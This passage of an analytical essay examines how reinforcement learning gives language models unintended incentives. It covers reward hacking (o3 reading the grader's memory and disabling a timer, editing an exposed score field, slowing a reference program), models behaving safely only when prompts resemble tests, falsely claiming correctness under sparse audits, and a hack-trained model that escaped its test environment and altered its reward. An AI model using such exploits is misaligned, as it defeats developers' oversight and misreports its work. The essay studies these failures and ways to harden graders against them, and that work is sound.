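Like the agent that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone, a language model can go wrong because its training left out part of real use. The main example in *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* is training without a user to whom the model can report failure. Suppose the model has tried every legitimate approach to a coding task without success. An engineer would tell the person who asked for the work, but if the training environment has no simulated user, such a message can't earn a reward. Only rollouts in which the model keeps going can be rewarded, so over many such tasks it could learn never to stop. As it becomes more capable, it can find smaller flaws in the grader while it keeps trying.

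Developers can add impossible tasks and reward the model for reporting that they are impossible. According to the essay, this may still leave a gap. If the tasks are impossible because a file is missing, the model finds out almost at once. It then learns that reporting failure is rewarded early in a task, but it is never rewarded for doing so after hours of work. A model that began training with a sensible habit of admitting failure at any stage could even lose that habit, because only persistence is rewarded on the long tasks.

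Besides admitting failure, a good engineer might tell a manager that the request is a bad idea, that it needs clarifying, or that a small change seemed acceptable. The companies that build training environments may disagree about which of these replies deserve a reward. Without a consistent rule to learn, the model may default to working at the task regardless of what the user would want. The author has no direct evidence that simulated users are sloppy or inconsistent, and calls the argument speculative.

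However, there is controlled evidence for its first step. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. A correct answer scored 1 and everything else scored 0. Since the problems were meant to be solvable, declining to answer never earned a reward, while guessing occasionally did. After training, the models declined to answer between 0 and 16 per cent of the questions in three unanswerable sets, and in most cases close to zero. All four had declined far more often before training.

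Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 per cent of the training problems with versions that another model had made unanswerable, for example by deleting a necessary number. On these problems, only "I don't know" scored 1. After this training, the three larger models declined to answer 70 to 99 per cent of unanswerable questions, even factual ones, although the added examples were all mathematical. The smallest model hardly changed on the mathematics. Accuracy on solvable problems fell by no more than about 5 percentage points on four of the five test sets, and by up to 10 points on the smallest test set, which had only 40 problems.

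A reward that never gives credit for "I don't know" can nearly eliminate that reply, and a modest number of examples can restore it. But when Shi and colleagues checked by hand a sample of the altered problems used to restore it, about 13 per cent were faulty. Any that were still solvable would have rewarded the model for giving up when it could have answered.

The fix may also work only under training conditions. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an instruction to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from the test prompts, the model's accuracy on such questions dropped to zero. Shi and colleagues appended their instruction to every question, so their models may depend on it too. A developer who adds the missing case therefore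 also has to vary the prompts in which it appears, or the model may learn to admit ignorance only when instructed to.

### Four games with planted loopholes

If an environment contains a loophole, will ordinary training find it? A team led by Pin-Yu Chen of IBM Research built four "vulnerability games" to find out, and presented the results at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 as *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*. Each game contained one deliberate flaw, and nothing told the models to exploit it. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes the designs:

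| Game | Planted flaw | Exploit that models learned |
|---|---|---|
| Context-conditional compliance | The style of a prompt reveals whether it resembles a safety test | Behave safely only when the prompt looks like a test |
| Audited self-grading | The model reports whether its own answer is correct, and audits are infrequent | Claim to be correct regardless of the answer |
| Proxy metric gaming | The reward for a summary counts word sequences shared with a reference text | Copy wording that scores well but makes a worse summary |
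| Reward tampering | The model submits its code in a structured file with an exposed score field | Change the score |

The self-grading game shows how a reward that looks sensible can favor dishonesty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 1 point for claiming success, 0 for admitting failure, and −5 if an audit catches a false claim. If audits cover one answer in ten, a false claim scores $0.9 \times 1 - 0.1 \times 5 = 0.4$ points on average. If they cover one in five, the average falls to −0.2, so admitting failure scores higher.

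The team trained base models, instruction-tuned models and models that write out their reasoning. It tracked how well they did the intended task, how often they cheated, and how many training steps passed before an exploit became the usual strategy. Models often learned to exploit the flaws. In the self-grading and compliance games, they found the exploit by chance, and the reward then made it more frequent. In the summary game, the metric rewarded the exploit from the beginning. Scores on the intended task sometimes stayed level or improved while cheating spread, so a developer watching only those scores could have missed the cheating.

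IBM Research presents these problems as broader than reward hacking because they can arise even when the reward is correct. That fits the compliance game, where a model can earn its reward by learning style instead of safety. It fits the other two games less well because their rewards are misspecified. One reward counts shared words, which is a poor measure of a summary's quality, and the other is a score that the model can edit, so it doesn't reliably measure anything.

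The two accounts also differ on how far the exploits carry over to new tasks. IBM Research likens them to general skills, but according to the study's abstract, they transfer "in structured but limited ways". The abstract's wording is safer to rely on. The researchers planted every flaw themselves, so the games show that models can find such loopholes, but not how many exist in the environments developers use.

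### Model answers as training data

The study also found that a model can learn an exploit from another model without being rewarded for it. "Student" models cheated more after being finetuned on the outputs of a "teacher" that had learned to cheat. In several cases, the cheating was less persistent in the students than in models that had learned it through reinforcement learning.

Developers regularly train models on the outputs of other models. According to OpenAI's post-mortem on GPT-4o, humans or existing models write the ideal answers that OpenAI uses for supervised finetuning. If those answers contain a habit that an earlier model was rewarded for, the next model imitates it whether or not the original reward still exists.

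Removing examples of reward hacking from the training data may not stop a model from learning it. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* describes an experiment in which researchers asked a model to solve Python problems and told it that it could write special cases to satisfy incorrect tests. They deleted every solution that did so, checked much of what remained by hand, and trained a model on the rest without that permission. The new model still hacked rewards far more often than it had before this training, apparently because it learned the habit from the reasoning in the honest solutions.

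### The goblins

In OpenAI's best-documented case, a reward and the reuse of model answers in training seem to have jointly produced a harmless habit. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a reward for playful style. The evidence ranges from word counts to changes in training, and some of it is much stronger than the rest.

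The first evidence came from usage statistics. After GPT-5.1 was released in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for the word "goblin" to be included in the investigation. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent, and the use of "gremlin" had risen by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time.

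The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. This option added a system prompt instructing the model to be a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy responses made up 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin", an average rate per response about 78 times that of other responses.

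Such figures show where a behaviour occurs and when it grew. They helped OpenAI decide where to look, since an internet fashion would have spread more evenly. But the Nerdy personality's prompt could have produced playful metaphors on its own, and people who choose that personality may talk about different things. Usage statistics can't separate these explanations from the effect of a reward.

OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to give higher scores to the outputs with these words in 76.2 per cent of the audited datasets.

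Comparing answers to the same task rules out the possibility that the words merely came up in tasks where every answer scored well. Weak optimisation spreads any trait that correlates with higher average scores, so a consistent advantage for answers that mention goblins is also good evidence that this reward made such answers more common. The size of this effect is unclear because OpenAI reports the share of datasets with an advantage but not how large the advantage was.

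Answers with goblins were probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness, so the comparison does not show that the word itself earned the points. If the reward favours a whole style, penalising one word may lead the model to use another instead. OpenAI did find related habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most uses of "frog" turned out to be legitimate.

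The comparison also didn't explain why goblins appeared without the Nerdy prompt, since OpenAI had applied the reward only with it. The company tracked mentions during training with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For instance, if the rate doubled from 1 in 100 answers to 2 in 100 with the prompt, it might double from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 without it. The habit could therefore spread everywhere and still look like a feature of one personality. OpenAI concludes that the behaviour transferred from the Nerdy training. The parallel rise supports this, though another part of the same training run could in principle have raised both rates.

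Finetuning data could then strengthen the habit. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours playful answers, some of which contain a creature word. The word becomes more frequent in rollouts, OpenAI uses some of those rollouts for supervised finetuning, and the next model produces the word more readily. A search of the finetuning data for GPT-5.5 turned up many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". This shows that finetuning could have strengthened the habit, but not by how much.

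Changes to training can give the strongest evidence if developers change one ingredient and keep the others fixed. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. But this was a change to the product rather than to training, and a fall was to be expected because that personality had produced two-thirds of the goblin mentions. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. It reports no results for a model trained after these two changes, and even a good result would not have shown which of them had worked.

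OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it had found the cause, which made the model an accidental test. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even in a comparison that excluded Nerdy responses. The Nerdy prompt therefore can't explain the increase, and the model must have acquired the habit in training. But GPT-5.5 differed from GPT-5.4 in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the increase came from the reward and how much from the recycled answers.

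A blog post, *how an rl glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, points out that OpenAI gives no absolute rates or confidence intervals, and does not say how much the prompt, the reward and the finetuning data each contributed. OpenAI could measure these contributions by training copies of one model with and without each factor. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and as a quicker remedy, OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt to suppress them. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for anyone who wants the goblins back.

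## Why the incentives cannot all be listed in advance

Developers can already name many unintended incentives, such as the incentive to agree with users or to hard-code test answers, but nobody can write a list of specific behaviours before training a language model and have good reason to believe it is complete. With a complete list, developers could correct the reward for each behaviour, or at least watch for it.

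The list has to be specific, because a phrase like "anything that scores better than it deserves" covers every incentive but gives a tester nothing to look for. Listing every incentive is possible for small enough problems. The owner of the robot that cleans three rooms could score all eight possible plans. It is impractical for a language model that chooses from 100,000 word fragments, because the model can write $10^{500}$ different answers of 100 fragments each. The theorem on hackable rewards shows that some change of policy would raise the proxy at the expense of the goal, but it does not identify the change.

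### Attributes combine

An answer has a length, a tone, a reading level, a number of examples, and other attributes, and the list has no natural end. Even if developers limited it to 100 attributes that an answer either has or lacks, these would form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. The combinations matter because a reward can depend on two attributes together without depending on either alone.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points when an answer both sounds confident and cites a source, or does neither, and subtracts 0.2 when it does only one. Suppose also that the starting model sounds confident in half its answers and, independently, cites a source in half. Confident answers then score the same on average as hesitant ones, and answers with sources score the same as those without. With $\beta = 0.05$, the tilting formula multiplies the odds that an answer has both attributes or neither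 by $e^8$, or about 3,000, so nearly every answer does after training. Each attribute still appears in half of all answers, so a developer who tracked them separately would see no change.

Real cases often involve attributes that nobody would have thought to track. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company threw away three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

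Wang and colleagues trace such problems to compression. Everything developers care about, including truthfulness, tone and safety, has to fit into one number, so very different answers can receive the same score. This explains why gaps exist, but the number of attributes is little guide to how many gaps matter. Most of the 161,700 triples probably have no noticeable effect on the reward. Developers cannot test every combination, but a sensible search might still find the important incentives.

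### Rewards that agree on the data

Preference data do not record why raters chose an answer, so different rewards can fit the data equally well. Suppose the preferred answer in every pair is accurate and cites a source, while the rejected answer does neither. A reward for accuracy and a reward for citations both fit these choices perfectly, but they would score an inaccurate answer with an invented citation differently, and no rater has seen such an answer. Reinforcement learning can lead the policy to produce such answers, and the preference data do not determine how the reward model will score them.

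Better data would resolve this example, but Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) that several rewards can fit equally well even with infinite data. Some of the remaining differences are harmless. For instance, adding ten points to every answer changes neither the raters' choices nor the best policy. More generally, developers often need only a reward with the same best policies as the true one (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

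*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) describes the most favourable case, in which raters see everything the policy does and choose with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. Their choices over all possible pairs then determine the best policy.

Oddly, this result relies on the raters being inconsistent. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives examples in which two rewards produce the same preferences when choices are consistent, but recommend different actions. Suppose actions A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 0 points under one reward and 3, 1 and 0 under another. A consistent rater who compares single actions ranks them A, B, C under both. But doing B twice is better than doing A and then C under the first reward (4 points to 3) and worse under the second (2 points to 3). An inconsistent rater would choose B over A more often under the first reward,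 and that difference in frequency would distinguish the two rewards.

No developer has comparisons of all possible pairs of answers, so the preference data leaves it ambiguous how a reward model will score unseen answers. Nobody can therefore work out the incentives from that data alone. Once the reward model exists, however, developers can give it an inaccurate answer with an invented citation and check the score. The argument does not settle how many incentives they could find this way, and it applies less to unit tests, because developers can read the tests' code.

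### Stronger policies find different exploits

A flaw in a reward matters only if the policy finds it, so a list of flaws that is adequate for one policy may be inadequate for the next. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated environments: driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and trained networks of different sizes on them. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest.

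| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards high average speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
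| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk but not the cost of treatment | Yes | No |

In the clearest case, the policy controlled cars joining a motorway and earned reward for the average speed of all traffic. Small networks merged their cars into the traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Networks past a certain size stopped their cars on the slip road instead. The cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, so average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because the stopped cars never arrived. A developer who had watched only small networks would have had no reason to list stopping among this reward's incentives.

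The thresholds also depend on which capability grows. Giving smooth movement too little weight did no harm as networks got larger, but training for longer on that kind of proxy eventually lowered the true reward. With the shooting penalty, which is listed as harmless in the table, some policies found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on. This bug was not one of the nine flaws that Pan and colleagues had designed.

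Some of the results depend on what counts as the true reward. The larger COVID policy imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It scored worse because restrictions without a visible outbreak may cause unrest. The larger insulin policy reduced the patient's risk but scored worse because it cost more. Many people would still prefer these two policies. The traffic result does not have this weakness, because drivers do not want to be stuck on a slip road.

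These networks found their exploits by trial and error. The essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that recent language models often reason about how a task is scored and then deliberately choose the hack, and that many of their hacks were beyond any model built before 2024. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 was asked to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The program searched the grader's memory for the correct answer, which the grader had already computed, and returned it. It also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the chip to finish, so it appeared to take almost no time. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time.

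METR found hacks in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. Hacks were more than 43 times as common on a second set. This may be because o3 could read the scoring code there, but those tasks were also harder and METR ran them with different software. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that a model built for long tasks had failed in ways that none of the company's existing evaluations covered. OpenAI discovered these failures through limited internal use, and paused access to the model until it had written new evaluations.

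Developers have missed simpler tricks than o3's, which an expert could perhaps have predicted by reading the grader closely. The essay on deliberate hacking describes a system from Sakana AI that wrote programs for graphics chips. One program did no work and returned an answer that the reference program had left in memory. Sakana released the system without noticing the trick, and outside researchers found it.

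### An incentive that a new algorithm revealed

Changing the training algorithm can have the same effect as making the policy stronger. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) worry about a system that improves its score by changing the people or data it deals with. A news recommender, for example, could predict clicks better by making its users more predictable. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would raise performance, and hidden if the learner would not pick up that behaviour more often than by chance, even with ample capacity and training. So the incentive is hidden from the learner, whether or not the developers know about it.

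They built two very simple "unit tests" for such incentives. In one, an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| | Agent defects now | Agent cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| It defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| It cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by half a point and lowers the next round's by one point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues used a learning rule that counts only the current reward, so the agent should defect. They treated defection as the correct behaviour because a learner that ignores the future has no reason to manipulate its surroundings for later gain.

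With ordinary training, the agents defected and passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. They didn't change the rewards or the short-sighted learning rule, yet the agents often cooperated. Agents that had been cooperating scored higher when the procedure compared them, so it copied them. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made cooperation more common.

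Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, without a population. They set it to ignore future rewards, but it still produced persistent cooperation in three of five runs. An agent that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so the algorithm credited the current move with points that the earlier move had earned.

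One proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each agent to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another agent gets the benefit of its cooperation. This reduced cooperation to nearly its original level, although it still reached 20 per cent with ten agents and replacement after every step. In a simulated news service, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but changed users' interests faster and further. Context swapping did not help there.

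These are toy models, and they do not show how often the same thing happens with language models. But developers of language models also compare versions and keep the best. A company that repeatedly chose the chatbot that kept users longest would be selecting for retention, even if it never rewarded retention in training. Someone who listed the incentives by inspecting only the training reward would miss this one.

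### What sampling misses

Developers can also wait until the model exists, sample its answers and list whatever they find. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction $p$ of answers, the chance that $n$ independent samples contain no case of it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest rate that is reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

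A behavior that never appears in 3,000 sampled conversations could still occur in 1,000 of every million. The calculator hacking that persisted in GPT-5.4 occurred in about 35 of every 100,000 turns, so a random sample of 3,000 turns would contain no examples of it about a third of the time.

Training can make a rare behaviour common after developers have looked for it and found nothing. Suppose a behaviour appears once in 100,000 answers and earns the bonus of 0.2 from the earlier example. If developers sample 3,000 answers before training, they have a 3 per cent chance of seeing it. One round of training multiplies its odds by 55, to about 1 in 1,800, and there is still a one in five chance that it won't appear in another 3,000 samples. If the developers then use the trained model as the new starting model and train again, the behaviour appears in about 3 per cent of answers.

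The bound also assumes that the samples resemble real use. METR's average of 0.7 per cent is a poor guide to any particular task, and on one task from the second set o3 eventually hacked in every run. A sample that leaves out such a task can miss a behaviour that occurs there every time. OpenAI's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) accepts that some "unknown unknowns" appear only when a model receives the full range of real requests.

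*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit that blind sampling missed but a model with access to the grader's source code found. The task was to speed up a program, and the score was the reference program's running time divided by the new program's. The model raised this ratio by slowing the reference program down, for a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. No model tried this in 49 attempts without access to the source code, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 6 per cent.

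### Do hacks fall into a few families?

Most known hacks seem to fit into a few families, so a list of families would be far shorter than a list of behaviours. *AI Finds A Way* uses only two families, flawed rewards and flawed environments. Wang and colleagues use four, based on whether the policy exploits surface features, shortcuts in reasoning, the grader or the environment. *RH-Detect* (2026) fits the labels of about ten earlier collections into a single scheme with categories such as style, tampering and sycophancy.

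Grouping incentives into families is useful in practice. Zhong and colleagues let models repair the graders of 100 tasks that shared the same scoring code, and pooled the repairs. The final grader for one task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from the task itself. Developers who know that policies tamper with timers can protect every timer at once, without imagining each method of tampering.

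However, the number of families depends on how finely one sorts. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, sort exploits in code alone into 54 categories. Knowing an exploit's broad family also gives little help in fixing it. In one task that Zhong and colleagues studied, models had to provide a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Models passed the tests by installing empty packages with the right names, by running a dummy process, or by replacing the program that reports the resolutions. All three exploits fake evidence that a display exists, but blocking one leaves the others open.

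*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) separates general hacks, such as editing the grader, from hacks that only someone who knows the task would recognise. In one of its tasks, an image classifier has to learn new classes without forgetting old ones, and the score is its average accuracy so far. A method that learns nothing new also forgets nothing, so it can match a serious method's score. Researchers also build families of hacks only from those they have found. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports the same limit in its own measurements, which detect only the two kinds of hack that its designers planted.

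Sorting incentives into families therefore answers much of the argument from the number of attributes, since nobody has to test every combination within a family. It also weakens the argument from stronger policies, because their new exploits often belong to old families. It does not help much with ambiguous preference data or rare behaviour. A developer who knows that reward models can favour style still does not know which style their own reward model favours, or how rarely the policy shows it.

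### Can models do the searching?

If capable models find exploits nobody thought of, developers can use those models to look for exploits before training begins. Zhong and colleagues set up a loop in which one model attacks a grader, another repairs it, and a third attempts the task honestly to check that correct work still passes. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the loop also moves the grader to a separate computing environment. The paper examines whether weaker models can prepare graders for stronger models.

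To a large extent, the incentives can be listed in advance. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to repair the graders of 102 command-line tasks, then had the stronger Claude Opus 5 attack them. When Opus 5 had no access to the grader's code, the repairs reduced the success rate of its attacks from 69.9 to 12.1 per cent. Its success rate at honest work fell only from 93.1 to 91.2 per cent.

When Opus 5 could read the code, its attacks succeeded 99.3 per cent of the time before the repairs and 63.1 per cent afterwards. The rate was still 96.1 per cent after the move to a separate environment. Two rounds of repair lowered it to 76.8 per cent, but later rounds helped less, leaving it at 67.0 per cent after ten and 63.1 per cent after fifteen. On 53 tasks in programming graphics chips, none of Opus 5's blind attacks, made without the code, succeeded after the repairs, but 81.1 per cent of its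 attacks with the code did, so exploits remained that the blind attacks missed.

Repairing a grader can also create new ways to exploit it. In a task about fixing a bug in an astronomy library, the attacking model disabled the function that compared answers. The repairing model wrote a new comparison function, and the next attack overwrote it. Later attacks invented answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the program early. Each repair produced a slightly different grader, so a list of exploits for the original would not have covered its replacements. Some flaws can't be repaired. Zhong and colleagues describe a task that requires securely wiping a file, where the grader can't distinguish a wiped file from one the policy only deleted.

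Even after a search, hackable tasks are hard to count. Zhong and colleagues found 323 among 1,968 tasks, whereas Zeng and colleagues report 409 among 1,860, although both audits used the same three models and five benchmarks and report the same 3,632 successful hacks. The whole difference comes from one family of overlapping benchmarks. Success rates after repair are also uncertain. Of the 295 tasks that Opus 5 could originally hack blind, 201 withstood three more attempts each, but three failures on a single task are compatible with a success rate of 63 per cent.

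This reply most weakens the arguments from attributes and from ambiguous data, because a searching model can look for high scores without naming attributes and can query a finished reward model directly. It also weakens the sampling argument, because an attacker with the grader's code can find exploits that random samples almost never contain. The argument from stronger policies is least affected. Zhong and colleagues respond that a searcher from the same generation as the policy will tend to know the same tricks. That is reasonable at the start of training, but a long run gives the policy far more attempts than the searcher had and rewards it for every new trick that works. Trial training runs can reveal some of these tricks beforehand.

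Search also works best when success is easy to recognise, as when a policy passes a test without doing the task. A tendency to mention goblins has no such clear sign. Sheahan's method is closer to an open-ended search. AI judges read real conversations, looked for ones in which the user's mood got worse, and assessed whether the model had caused this. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models, and the judges found faults nobody had told them to look for, such as ending eight replies in a row with the same offer. But the method works only after people have used the model, and it could easily miss flattery, which tends to improve the user's mood.

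### Listing only the harmful incentives

Developers could tolerate a few harmless quirks like the goblins. If they need to find only the harmful incentives, they can ignore most combinations of attributes and most disagreements between reward models that fit the same data. This is the most useful of the replies because it directs effort towards the incentives that matter. But an incentive's harm may not be visible in the behaviour it first rewards.

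Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments that models had hacked or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked computer systems, altered its own reward function and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, nor did the public models that Anthropic tested. A list of harmful incentives that left out ordinary cheating on coding tasks would have missed the cause of this behaviour. However, Anthropic does not regard cheating in training as the only cause of misaligned behaviour. The training also used an unusually high concentration of hackable environments, so the experiment does not show that a few among thousands would have the same effect.

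Developers also cannot count on noticing the damage afterwards and tracing it to the incentive. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the deliberately misaligned model could still look largely normal on broad safety evaluations. After Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic reported that it had found no sign of misalignment that severe in its pre-release audits.

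If the list is restricted to harmful incentives, the argument from stronger policies applies almost unchanged, since a more capable policy can turn a harmless flaw into a harmful one. The sampling argument matters more, because a rate of 1 in 1,000 is a nuisance for an odd metaphor but serious for advice that could get someone killed. Anthropic notes elsewhere that some failures may be too rare or too recent for any benchmark to measure.

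People also have to agree on which flaws count as harmful. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for reward hacking, broken tasks or faulty configuration. It later found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer.

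## Correlation with reward and three meanings of cause

Developers usually first notice an unintended incentive as a correlation, when answers with some attribute score better than answers without it. OpenAI found such a correlation when it compared outputs with and without "goblin". The claim that the reward gave the model a causal incentive to mention goblins can mean three things, and each can be true when the others are false.

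Suppose a model has begun to write many of its answers as lists. Each of the questions below needs its own intervention.

| Question | What to change | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring: does a list raise an answer's reward? | The format of a finished answer, and nothing else | The score |
| Training: does training on this reward make lists more common? | The reward, before training a fresh copy of the starting model | How many lists the new model writes |
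| Motive: does the trained model write lists because it expects a grader to reward them? | What the trained model believes about its grader | Whether it goes on writing lists |

A model could write lists to please a grader that ignores them, so its motive need not depend on the actual reward. Højmark and colleagues test for such motives by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what the grader likes.

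The training and motive questions differ in timing. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) separates changes that come before a policy is chosen from changes that come after. In its example, a mouse on slippery ice goes left or right, and the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If the experimenters move the cheese to the left for many trials, the mouse can learn to go left, but if they move it once without warning, the mouse still goes right. Most trained policies resemble the mouse on that single trial, because their parameters no longer change. The paper therefore counts the training process as an agent, since it would produce a different policy in a different world, but it generally doesn't count the frozen policy as one. The distinction is less clear for language models, because a frozen model can read about a change in its prompt and act on it. It therefore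 makes sense to ask about a language model's motives in a way that it doesn't for the boat in CoastRunners.

### A habit that earns nothing

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to one request, and the grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

| | Correct | Wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a list | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Without a list | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| All answers | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |

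Answers with lists score 0.25 above the mean on average. But the grader checks only correctness, so reformatting any of the eight answers would not change its score.

The answer to the training question can still be yes. A common kind of reinforcement learning subtracts the group's average from each reward, then makes answers that scored above average more likely and those below it less likely. Here each correct answer counts as +0.5 and each wrong one as −0.5. The four answers with lists add up to +1 and the other four to −1, so the net effect is to increase any parameter that makes lists more likely in general.

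Biologists have an equation for this. George Price split the change in a trait's average into selection and transmission, as *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) explains:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + T$$

Let $z$ be 1 for an answer with a list and 0 otherwise, and let $w$ be the answer's relative fitness, which is its fitness divided by the average. $T$ covers systematic differences between parents and offspring, such as mutation. If answers leave copies in proportion to their reward, $w$ is 2 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The covariance is then 0.25, and lists go from half of all answers to three quarters. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (2023) applies the same idea to reinforcement in a single individual, where the covariance gives the change in average behaviour. Shapira and colleagues'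 rule for sycophancy is the same covariance, with $e^{r/\beta}/Z$ as the relative fitness.

The covariance is the same regardless of why lists and correct answers occur together, so training can select an attribute that has no effect on the reward.

However, how common lists become depends on why their share rises. The starting model may tend to write lists when it works carefully, in which case training that strengthens careful work also makes lists more common. Under the tilting formula, the share of answers with lists then can't rise past 75 per cent, because correct answers without lists gain just as much as correct answers with them. If the grader also gave a bonus of 0.2 for a list, then with $\beta = 0.05$ the share would pass 99 per cent. The two cases could look similar early in training.

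Or perhaps writing a list helps the policy get the answer right by making it take one step at a time. Reformatting finished answers would miss this effect, so an experimenter would have to impose the format before the policy starts writing.

The correlation between lists and correct answers could also be luck. If format and correctness were unrelated, at least three of the four correct answers would still contain lists in 17 of the 70 equally likely arrangements, or about 24 per cent. The opposite pattern is just as likely, so chance correlations tend to cancel out over many batches, and lists would rise steadily only if the correlation lasted.

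A lasting correlation can still disappear by the end of training. Once every answer is correct, none scores above the average, and training stops making lists more or less common. The model still tends to write lists, but a developer who compared the finished model's scores would find no correlation between lists and reward.

An attribute that does raise the reward can also become rarer. If we swap the two rows of the table, so that only one list in four is correct, and add 0.1 to the reward of every list, lists average 0.35 and other answers 0.75. The share of lists then falls from 50 to 41 per cent with $\beta = 1$, but rises to 71 per cent with $\beta = 0.05$, because a small $\beta$ favours the top-scoring answers, which here are the correct lists.

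Even the rollouts and rewards together may not be enough to answer the training question. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment with two saved versions of a model, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later. The researchers trained both on the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards, which favour no attribute on average. The two versions still learned differently, and the difference must have come from the starting models. In Price's terms, such changes belong in $T$, so a developer who computed only the covariance would not predict them.

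### Drawing the incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers developers a way to find incentives before training, using causal influence diagrams. In these graphs, each arrow stands for a direct causal influence, and the arrows never form a loop. One node is the decision, one or more are the utility that the system optimises, and the rest are whatever else the analyst thinks relevant. An arrow from a node into the decision means that the system knows that node's value when it decides.

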